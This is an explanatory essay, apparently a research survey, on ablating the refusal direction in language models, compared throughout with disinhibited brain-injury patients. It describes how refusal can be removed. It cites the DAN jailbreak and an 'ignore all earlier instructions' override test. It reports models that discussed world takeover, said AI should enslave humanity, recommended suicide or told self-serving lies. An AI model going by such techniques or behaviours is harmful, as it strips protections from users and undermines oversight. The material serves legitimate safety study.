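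This test is weaker than it looks, because refusals also often begin with "No". In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader asked whether the refusal direction makes a model decline to answer or merely makes it produce words like "No". The researchers replied that the direction seems mostly to produce such words. If so, strengthening it would make "No" more likely whether or not the model judged the request harmful. The comparison of internal activity doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate in the model.

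Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated part of the experiment in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, with mixed results. Strengthening the harmfulness direction reversed 33 per cent of a Qwen model's answers. It seemed to reverse 23 per cent of a Llama model's answers, but that effect disappeared in a more carefully controlled run.

### Moral judgement after ablation

Zhao and colleagues mostly strengthened directions, so their results do not show how removing the refusal direction affects a model's judgement. Reblitz-Richardson removed it from three assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Before and after the removal, each model answered 48 multiple-choice questions about whether conduct was right or wrong and received a separate set of harmful requests.

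| Model | Harmful requests refused, before | After | Moral accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 57.5% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Qwen | 100% | 0% | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama | 90% | 47.5% | 0.75 | 0.604 |

The small changes in OLMo and Qwen were within the range that removing random directions produced. Llama's accuracy fell from 36 correct answers out of 48 (75 per cent) to 29 (60 per cent). Removing random directions of the same size left it at about 74.7 per cent on average, so the fall was not a general effect of removing a direction. The size of the fall is uncertain because there were only 48 questions, and the 95 per cent interval runs from 6 to 25 percentage points.

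Llama's moral accuracy also began to fall before its refusals did. When Reblitz-Richardson removed half of the direction's strength, accuracy dropped by about 8 percentage points, but the model still refused 90 per cent of harmful requests. The loss of accuracy therefore cannot result from refusing less.

Reblitz-Richardson's explanation is that refusal depends on a wide range of moral information in Llama, but mostly on a narrow signal of harm in OLMo. If so, removing the direction from Llama also removed some of the information the model needed to judge right and wrong, much as deleting the part in the toy example changed the first number.

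The evidence comes from pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help handling the employer's money honestly.

1. The experimenter runs both requests through the model and records the internal activity for each.
2. Copying activity from one request into the processing of the other shifts the model's internal signal towards or away from refusal.
3. The experimenter then repeats the copying, but restricts it to the patterns that carry moral content.
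4. If the restricted copy shifts the signal almost as much as the full copy, refusal must depend heavily on moral content.

At the same depth in both networks, the restricted copy reproduced 85 per cent of the full effect on refusal in Llama and 43 per cent in OLMo. This supports the explanation, but the models also differ in their developers, training data and much else, any of which could account for the gap instead. The experiments used only a few dozen pairs.

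Reblitz-Richardson also found two cases in which removing a single direction did not have the expected effect. In GPT-OSS, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, removing a single direction never eliminated refusal without also making the text incoherent. The best coherent result turned only 4 per cent of refusals into answers. In OLMo, the effect depended on how the refusal direction was removed. With a different technique, refusals rose from 62 to 78 out of 100, as the model newly refused 33 requests and newly accepted 17. Removing random directions in the same way changed none of its decisions.

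### When the model learns to refuse

The research institute Ai2, which developed OLMo, has published versions of the model from many points in its training, so Reblitz-Richardson could compare when moral patterns and the refusal direction appeared. The moral patterns formed early. After 1,000 training steps, their similarity to the patterns at the end of base training was already 0.87. In post-training, they changed during supervised fine-tuning and barely changed after that.

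The refusal direction was mostly new. Its similarity to the closest counterpart in the base model was 0.155, about twice what random patterns would usually reach, so the base model had only a weak precursor of it.

Joad and colleagues cite work by Kissane and colleagues, who found in 2024 that base models already refuse a substantial share of requests and that the refusal direction from an assistant also works in its base model. They took this to mean that post-training amplifies something already present. This is compatible with Reblitz-Richardson's finding if a base model can imitate refusals from the ordinary writing it was trained on, and post-training then builds a more reliable mechanism for the same behaviour. Reblitz-Richardson traced how the direction developed in only one model, so it may have developed differently in others.

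### Decisions with nothing to refuse

If ablation removed only refusals, a model should behave as before on tasks that it never refuses. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this with stock market predictions. Two assistants, one from the Gemma family and one from the Qwen family, played the research director of an investment fund. Each week they received briefings and a debate about a Polish company and bet on whether its share price would rise or fall. They also stated their confidence and wrote a sentence criticising their decision.

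The experiment covered 60 companies over 18 weeks, with five attempts at each decision. It tested each assistant in its original form and with its refusal direction removed, for a total of 21,600 decisions. The original models never refused, yet the altered versions behaved differently.

| Change after ablation | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Bets on a rise | Up 12.2 percentage points | Up 7.4 percentage points |
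| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | Down 0.008 | Up 0.109 |
| Length of the self-criticism | Up 4.0 words | Up 7.4 words |
| Words of doubt per 100 words of self-criticism | From 3.7 to 2.7 | From 3.5 to 1.3 |

The altered models were more optimistic both in weeks when the market rose and in weeks when it fell, so a rising market alone does not explain their optimism. They were no better at predicting prices. They still kept to the required answer format, which makes general damage a less likely explanation.

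Fafuła argues that these results count against "disinhibition", the idea that ablation frees an attitude the model already had. The original models had refused nothing, so no refusal was holding an attitude back. Fafuła would also expect disinhibition to make both models more confident, but Gemma became slightly less confident.

Neither argument is conclusive. A model can answer every question while its refusal direction still makes its answers a little more cautious. Removing the direction would then make the model less cautious, which would fit the rise in optimism and the fall in words of doubt. The argument from confidence relies on Gemma's average, which changed by less than one point on a scale of 100. The share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16 to 30 per cent, which gives the argument some support, but Fafuła chose that cut-off after seeing the data.

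Fafuła also did not test versions with a random direction removed, the control that made the Llama result convincing. Some of the changes might therefore follow from almost any alteration of this kind. A third party made both altered models by a method that is not fully public. The task was in Polish and covered a single role, so the models might not be more optimistic about anything else.

Small technical differences can also produce false results in these comparisons. In an earlier trial, Fafuła found that ablation removed doubt, but the two versions of the model had been compressed differently, and the finding about stated confidence was not reproduced in a cleaner test. During the main study, an outdated formatting file garbled the instructions to the altered Gemma model, so Fafuła discarded and repeated that run. The optimism result is the most trustworthy because Fafuła predicted it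 in writing before collecting the data and it appeared in both model families.

### Detecting a planted concept

Removing the refusal direction can also improve a model's performance. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports experiments on whether models can detect interference with their own internal activity. The researchers, several from the Anthropic Fellows Program, worked mainly with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma assistant.

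1. They identified the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as bread, and did this for 500 concepts.
2. They told the model that they could plant "thoughts" in its activity and would do so in half of the trials.
3. In some trials they added the pattern for one concept to the model's activity, and in others they added nothing.
4. They asked whether the model detected a planted thought and, if so, what it was about.
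5. Another language model classified the answers.

In one trial with the concept of garlic planted, the assistant said it detected a thought about garlic and could "practically smell it". More often, it said it detected nothing. Removing the refusal direction made correct detection much more common.

| Version of the model | Reports a thought when there is one | Reports a thought when there is none |
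|---|---|---|
| Base model | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Assistant | 10.8% | 0% |
| Assistant after ablation | 63.8% | 7.3% |

Ablation also raised the share of trials in which the assistant named the right concept from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent. The researchers found improvements of varying size in four other assistants, though the average gain in OLMo was negligible. Removing a random direction of the same size usually brought no improvement.

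The altered model may have become readier to report planted concepts without becoming more sensitive to them. Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate these two possibilities, can be used to estimate how a more cautious model with the same sensitivity would behave. Under the theory's usual assumptions, if caution lowered the detection rate to 10.8 per cent, the model would give a false alarm in only about 0.1 per cent of trials, which an experiment could easily record as zero. The figures are therefore what we would expect if ablation only lowered the model's threshold for answering yes.

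This fits the researchers' explanation that post-training teaches assistants to deny having thoughts or internal states, and that this denial makes their reports less accurate. To test it, they retrained five assistants on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer affirmed some counterpart of an internal state. Detection improved in all five, while false alarms stayed near zero. Training the models instead to use emotional language produced many more false alarms, and training them to hedge had no effect, so a change of tone does not explain the improvement.

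Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that ablation releases something. The assistant could already detect planted concepts, and a learned habit of denial seems to have kept it from reporting them. But the setting is very artificial, and detecting a planted pattern may have little to do with other kinds of self-knowledge. The researchers also had to plant the concepts more weakly than in most of their other tests, because stronger ones made the altered model incoherent.

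The model learned to detect planted thoughts during post-training, so ablation did not restore an ability it had before then. The base model reported a planted thought about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there was one, so it could not tell the difference. The researchers traced detection in the assistant to a circuit in which some components respond to the disturbance and switch off others that promote the answer "No". This circuit was absent from the base model and still worked after ablation. In OLMo, the ability first appeared in preference training, not in the supervised fine-tuning before it.

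## Is a model without its refusal direction like a patient without frontal control?

Some AI researchers describe language models in terms of brain injury. In *Nevermind*, Kim (2024) introduces Phineas Gage beside DAN, short for "Do Anything Now", a prompt that early ChatGPT users entered to make it play a character without rules. Kim quotes Harlow's description of Gage, attributes Gage's behaviour to a loss of inhibition and concludes that "His filter was gone". On this view, people have harmful thoughts, and a filter controls which ones they voice.

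Like Ferrier and Sacks, Kim relies on Harlow's interpretation of Gage, so the comparison adds no evidence for the release hypothesis. Kim also writes that DAN, unlike Gage, arguably "never had a real filter to begin with".

Other writers use clinical terms without comparing the model to a particular kind of patient. *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model's failure to refuse as a "behavioural-control pathology", in which harmful instructions activate components for practical action more than those for legal and moral evaluation. A footnote in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* uses "brain damage" to describe the incoherence of an ablated model under strong interference. Fafuła, who rejects the idea that ablation releases something held in check, calls its effects "not liberation but collateral damage".

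Two works use "lobotomize" for the training that produces refusals rather than for their removal. Kim applies it to safety training, which alters a model to stop it producing certain kinds of text. Kissane and colleagues write in a 2024 post, *Base LLMs refuse too*, that one model almost seems to be "lobotomized by fine-tuning". So writers don't agree on whether the injury is the loss of refusals or the training that produced them.

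### What the two cases share

Ablating the refusal direction changes what a model does without teaching it anything, which is the best reason to compare it with a brain injury. Arditi and colleagues only removed a direction, so a model that writes a phishing email afterwards must already have been able to write one. Likewise, Gage must already have known the swear words he used after his injury. But being able to do something doesn't imply a drive to do it, since nearly every adult could write a threatening letter and very few want to.

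Knowledge that an act is harmful can also survive in both cases. *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026) studies models that pass a text through the same layers several times. An experimenter can reduce the number of passes, or loops, without retraining. The researchers measured harm detection with a probe, a simple program for telling harmful from harmless requests using only the model's internal activity.

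| Share kept by one small model, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking | Two loops | One loop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm detection | 100% | 96% |
| Refusal | 78% | 16% |

Refusal fell much faster than harm detection in all three models tested. JS showed a similar gap, judging every forbidden act to be wrong but continuing to hit nurses. However, refusal clearly fell faster than general ability in only one of the three models, so in the other two its loss may have been part of a wider decline. The probe also shows only that the model contains information about harm, which is weaker evidence of knowledge than JS's ability to state the rule when asked.

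Some models do express disapproval of what they have done. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, 2026) examined "helpful-only" models, which comply with harmful requests. Researchers use them for tasks such as testing dangerous abilities. Two of them, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a Qwen-based model called Jinx, often expressed regret when a user questioned them about a harmful answer, and so sound like the shoplifter who takes something he wants and later says he feels guilty.

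The regret counts against the idea that removing refusals reveals a model that had wanted to do harm all along. If anything, an objection to harm remained in these two models. But the regret may not mean much, because it appeared in reply to a question and could be one more habit from post-training. When Khursheed and colleagues trained models on a written description of a consistently helpful-only character, the models very rarely expressed regret.

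### The user's aim and the model's

When someone asks an ablated model for a phishing email, the aim of deceiving people comes from the user. The model fulfils the request much as the original version would fulfil a request for a birthday message. Nobody asked the patient who propositions his neighbour to do so. The model's compliance therefore shows that it no longer refuses, but does not show that it has any aim of its own.

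Kim's own experiment supports the same point. Kim told models of various sizes never to output the word "sandwich", asked them a question whose answer involved a sandwich, and then told them to ignore all earlier instructions and repeat that they hated sandwiches. The larger models were more likely to break the first rule because they obeyed the later instruction. The smallest seemed to resist, but only because they were worse at following instructions in general.

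A better test is to see what a model does when nobody asks it for anything harmful. The forum post *What happens when we remove safety-conscious refusal tendencies from a model* (2026) describes conversations of up to 50 turns between two copies of a Gemma assistant, either both the original model or both a version altered to stop refusing. Both kinds of pair were told they had complete freedom to do what they wanted, and both tended to end in the same loop of blissful farewells. The alteration did affect the model's choice of words, from which a program could identify the version about 80 per cent of the time, but the altered pairs did not turn to harm.

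The two versions differed far more when the opening prompt invited them to "scheme, deceive, or harm". The original soon raised safety concerns, while the altered version discussed how to take over the world. The author also tried prompts that said the models had escaped their training but did not mention harm. A separate safety program found most of the harmful messages in the conversations that began with the explicit invitation to harm.

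This is fairly good evidence against a strong hidden drive, because a model with a strong drive to do harm should have needed less encouragement. But the evidence comes from one model, with no comparison version that had a random direction removed. The model also ran without step-by-step reasoning, and the two copies could only talk.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-4o used inside OpenAI recommended suicide to users who had not raised the subject. OpenAI's researchers think this probably came from the helpful-only training, which is different from ablation. Training can add new behavior, so the case does not show that the original GPT-4o had a suppressed tendency to give such advice.

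The evidence on ablation is mixed. Khursheed and colleagues found some misaligned behaviour in an ablated Qwen model, though much less than in Jinx. A researcher who replied to their post reported, after a week of similar experiments, that ablation left the models' other tendencies intact. The researcher also found that training models to comply produced some hostile or power-seeking behaviour, and much more of it when the example answers were enthusiastic than when they were neutral. If losing refusals were enough to release a drive, the tone of the examples should have made little difference. The reply gave no figures, so these results are only a lead to follow up.

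Ablation can also expose behaviour unrelated to a suppressed wish. Qwen's developers train it not to answer questions on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. Khursheed and colleagues reported how often the models refused such questions or answered them in the party's terms.

| Model, with reasoning switched on | Refused | Answered in the party's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 21% | 72.5% |
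| Ablated Qwen | 0% | 96.5% |

After ablation, almost every answer took the party's side, which is evidence against the idea that the refusals were hiding a franker, more critical opinion. The original model already answered most of the questions this way, and ablation seems to have extended the pattern to the rest. The ability to detect planted thoughts, which ablation made easier to observe, also came from post-training, so whatever a refusal hides may itself be a product of training.

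Ablation has mixed effects outside refusal, as Fafuła's results on confidence showed. It lowered the confidence that Gemma reported, but the altered model did not change its bets any more often when the same question was repeated. All the models gave inconsistent answers only 5 to 9 per cent of the time.

### What base models do with harmful requests

In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane and colleagues found that three fairly small base models refused an average of 48 per cent of 100 harmful requests, while the assistants built from them refused an average of 90 per cent. If refusal training holds back a harmful disposition, we might expect the base models to comply with anything. The base models and the assistants both refused only 3 per cent of harmless requests, so the base models were not refusing at random. The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as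 "I cannot", so they may have missed some refusals that were worded differently.

The assistant's refusal direction already controlled refusal in two of the base models, from the Qwen and Gemma families. Adding it made them refuse over 88 per cent of harmful requests, and removing it nearly eliminated their refusals.

Readers of the post objected that these may not have been pure base models. Their developers trained them after ChatGPT's release, so the training text may have included ChatGPT's refusals. One reader pointed out that Qwen2, a later model than the one tested, learned partly from text written by earlier Qwen models and from examples of instructions and answers.

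The third model, LLaMA 1, is more informative because its training text predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of harmful requests, but its replies were short and blunt, and it often claimed that it did not understand or could not help. Removing a single direction did not stop it from refusing. Post-training seems to have built a largely new mechanism in this model, as it did in the OLMo model that Reblitz-Richardson traced through training.

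Pythia, another base model whose training text is public, refused only 13 per cent of harmful requests. It refused all of them when the prompt began with a sentence describing a helpful and polite assistant, though many of these refusals were also claims of inability. Polite assistants in ordinary writing often refuse to help with crimes, so a refusal is a plausible continuation of the text. One reader remarked that the same model would probably predict that a "henchman" is much less scrupulous than an "assistant".

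Khursheed and colleagues found further evidence that some of the restraint comes from base training. They trained base models to follow instructions using only harmless conversations about mathematics. The models then followed instructions on other subjects, but some often refused harmful ones without having been taught to.

The base model can continue a text as a scrupulous character or an unscrupulous one, depending on what comes before. Post-training makes one kind of character the default, so it does not simply cover up a model that would do anything. It would be equally misleading to call the henchman or the assistant the model's true self.

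Neurologists lack this kind of evidence because they mostly depend on relatives' memories, whereas a researcher can give a base model the same request a thousand times. But the original assistant is the counterpart of the healthy adult, and the base model is closer to a full record of the patient's childhood.

### Comparing patient and model

| | Patient with frontal damage | Model after ablation |
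|---|---|---|
| Did the disposition exist before? | Seldom known; relatives' memories are the main evidence | The ability did; researchers can test the original and base models for more |
| Does it act unasked? | Often, as in theft, sexual advances and stalking | Little sign of it so far |
| How selective is the change? | Uneven: appetite for food may grow while interest in sex falls | Mainly harmful requests, though other kinds of refusal also decline |
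| Are there side effects? | Apathy, loss of empathy, poor planning | More optimism; worse moral judgement in one model |
| Is it reversible? | Sometimes after a tumour, not in dementia | Yes, by putting the direction back |

The patient usually loses more than the model, in which ablation targets one pattern of activity. *Behavioral Variant Frontotemporal Dementia and Social and Criminal Transgressions*, a review, attributes patients' offences to a combination of problems with reading social situations, regulating behaviour, understanding other minds and feeling emotions such as embarrassment and empathy. It also finds evidence of damage to the moral sense.

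The model allows a cleaner experiment because a researcher can remove and restore its refusal direction as often as necessary, even in the middle of a conversation, whereas the schoolteacher's behaviour came and went with his tumour only twice. In both cases, though, reversing the change helps identify its cause without showing whether a drive held in check was released.

The biggest difference is that an ablated model rarely acts unasked, as disinhibited patients do, so a better clinical parallel might be utilisation behaviour. A patient who puts on a pair of spectacles because they are within reach needs no long-standing wish to wear them. An ablated model likewise responds to the prompt it is given. The conversations between Gemma models fit this well, since talk of world domination appeared mostly when the prompt had invited it.

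Utilisation behaviour is a closer parallel than a released appetite, but it still misleads. A patient who uses every object in reach is behaving abnormally. The original model already does what users ask as a matter of course, and ablation removes an exception to that normal behaviour. The user has also asked the model to act, whereas nobody has asked the patient to put on a pair of spectacles lying on a desk.

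Khursheed and colleagues found that most of the helpful-only models kept helping with harmful requests even when their standing instructions told them to refuse, although they could follow other standing instructions. A perfectly obedient model would have refused. These models seem to have lost a specific ability to refuse but kept much of their other control over what they do. A patient with utilisation behaviour has a more general problem, because almost any familiar object can set off an action.

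### Training a model to be antisocial

Researchers can also make a model behave badly by training it instead of ablating its refusal direction. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The retrained model then gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it might reply that AI should enslave humanity. Nature Asia's Japanese-language summary of the paper (2026) reports that the retrained model gave such hostile or dangerous answers about 20 per cent of the time on a chosen set of questions, and that the original model never did.

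The effect is less general than it first seemed. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 openly available models. It tended to appear after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, used even less training material. The "dark triad" consists of the personality traits narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). The researchers trained seven assistants, including GPT-4o and Llama, to give the most extreme answers to questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits. The Machiavellian set had only 36 items. They then tested the models with a different personality questionnaire, moral dilemmas and a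 game in which lying could earn money at another player's expense.

| Measure (average) | Original models | Trained on psychopathy | Trained on Machiavellianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy score, from 1 to 5 | 2.16 | 3.58 | 3.86 |
| Machiavellianism score, from 1 to 5 | 2.73 | 3.96 | 4.22 |
| Accepts harm that has no good justification | 22% | 50% | 54% |
| Accepts harm that serves a greater good | 50% | 71% | 71% |
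| Self-serving lies, out of 3 chances | 1.03 | 1.53 | 1.43 |

Lulla and colleagues conclude that the models already contained such personalities and that a little training activated them. Psychopathy scores changed more than the others, so the researchers also speculate that safety training suppresses the psychopathic personality most, which is very close to the release hypothesis.

The results support the first idea better than the second. Thirty-six questionnaire answers are far too few to teach a model what a manipulative person is like, so the training must have drawn on something it had already learned. But psychopathy scores started lowest and so had the most room to rise. The researchers also trained the same assistants to give the opposite answers, and their scores for all three traits fell below those of the original models. If the rise in scores meant that the original models were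 suppressing a manipulative personality, this fall would mean that they were suppressing an unusually kind one as well. A simpler explanation is that they could imitate many sorts of people and brief training selected one. The training also left the models less able to follow ordinary instructions, so their questionnaire answers may be weak evidence of how they would behave in a longer task.

Examining a model's internals gives a better idea of whether bad behaviour needs something to drive it or only the loss of a restraint. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) compares GPT-4o's internal activity before and after it learned to give bad advice. Some features (patterns of activity associated with a particular theme) became stronger, including several linked to malicious characters. Others became weaker, including many linked to explaining things and giving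 sensible advice.

1. Strengthening a malicious feature in the original model made it misbehave.
2. Weakening the same kind of feature in a misaligned model made it behave better.
3. Strengthening a helpful feature in a misaligned model also made it behave better. The most effective one brought misaligned answers below 1 per cent.
4. Weakening a helpful feature in the original model usually did little to make it misbehave.

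The last result matters most for the release hypothesis, because if helpful features were brakes on a malicious drive, weakening them should have released it. The researcher describes the malicious features as "active drivers" of misalignment and the helpful ones as protective. The result fits a strengthened drive better than lost brakes, although the experiments changed one feature at a time, and weakening many helpful features together might have a larger effect.

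Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, also trace the effect to something that pushes the model towards misbehaviour. They found a direction in Qwen models that causes emergent misalignment and that they could transplant between models.

Restraint still seems to play some part. When OpenAI rewarded a reasoning model for giving wrong information or writing insecure code, the version trained only to be helpful became the most misaligned. Safety training may make a model harder to corrupt, even if removing refusals does not corrupt it.

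The training probably strengthens patterns that the model already had. OpenAI found the malicious features with a tool trained on the activity of GPT-4o's base model, so the base model could presumably represent malicious characters before post-training. Representing such a character is different from having a malicious drive, just as a novelist can write a convincing murderer without wanting to kill anyone. The patterns began to govern the model's ordinary answers only after further training, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that a small number of correct examples was enough to suppress them again. The closest human case is the patient who starts gambling after taking a dopamine agonist.

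### What would show a held-back drive?

The release hypothesis would gain real support if an ablated model began to pursue harm nobody asked for. An experiment could test for this.

1. Prepare the base model, the original assistant, the ablated assistant, and several copies of the assistant that have each lost a random direction of the same size.
2. Give each of them long tasks with no harmful request but plenty of opportunities for harm. A model might manage a shop's stock, for example, while having access to customers' card details.
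3. Make sure that the harm would not help with the task, so that a model has no reason to do it on the user's behalf.
4. Record how often each model does harm anyway, whether it takes extra trouble to do so, and whether it returns to the same aim in different tasks.
5. Put the refusal direction back and see whether the behaviour stops.

A single theft of card details would not be enough evidence, because a damaged model may do all sorts of odd things. The ablated assistant would have to do harm clearly more often than copies that had lost random directions. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows how such experiments can mislead. The researchers damaged language models to imitate aphasia, the loss of language after a brain injury, and found a direction associated with each kind of damage. Removing that direction seemed to undo the impairment, but it also disrupted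 the answers of undamaged models, so the apparent recovery did not show that the damage worked through that direction.

Base models sometimes write about villains because many stories contain them. If the ablated assistant did harm no more often than the base model playing an assistant, it might only be continuing the task as a story. A higher rate of harm, with persistent effort towards the same end, would be harder to explain this way.

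No published experiment described here meets all these conditions. The conversations between Gemma models come closest. They showed little sign of a drive, but they did not include the random-direction copies or the base model.

A negative result would not prove that a model has no harmful drives. The refusal direction mainly responds to requests, and something else might restrain a model that acts on its own initiative, much as most of the veterans with orbitofrontal wounds never became violent. A positive result would not be conclusive either, because ablation might have created the aim. To rule this out, researchers would need to examine the original assistant's internal activity during the same tasks. If they found activity that was already promoting the theft of the card details, and the refusal direction was cancelling its effect, they would have observed a drive being held in check.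 Neurologists cannot examine a patient's earlier brain activity in this way, and the closest evidence they could hope for is a diary from before the illness.
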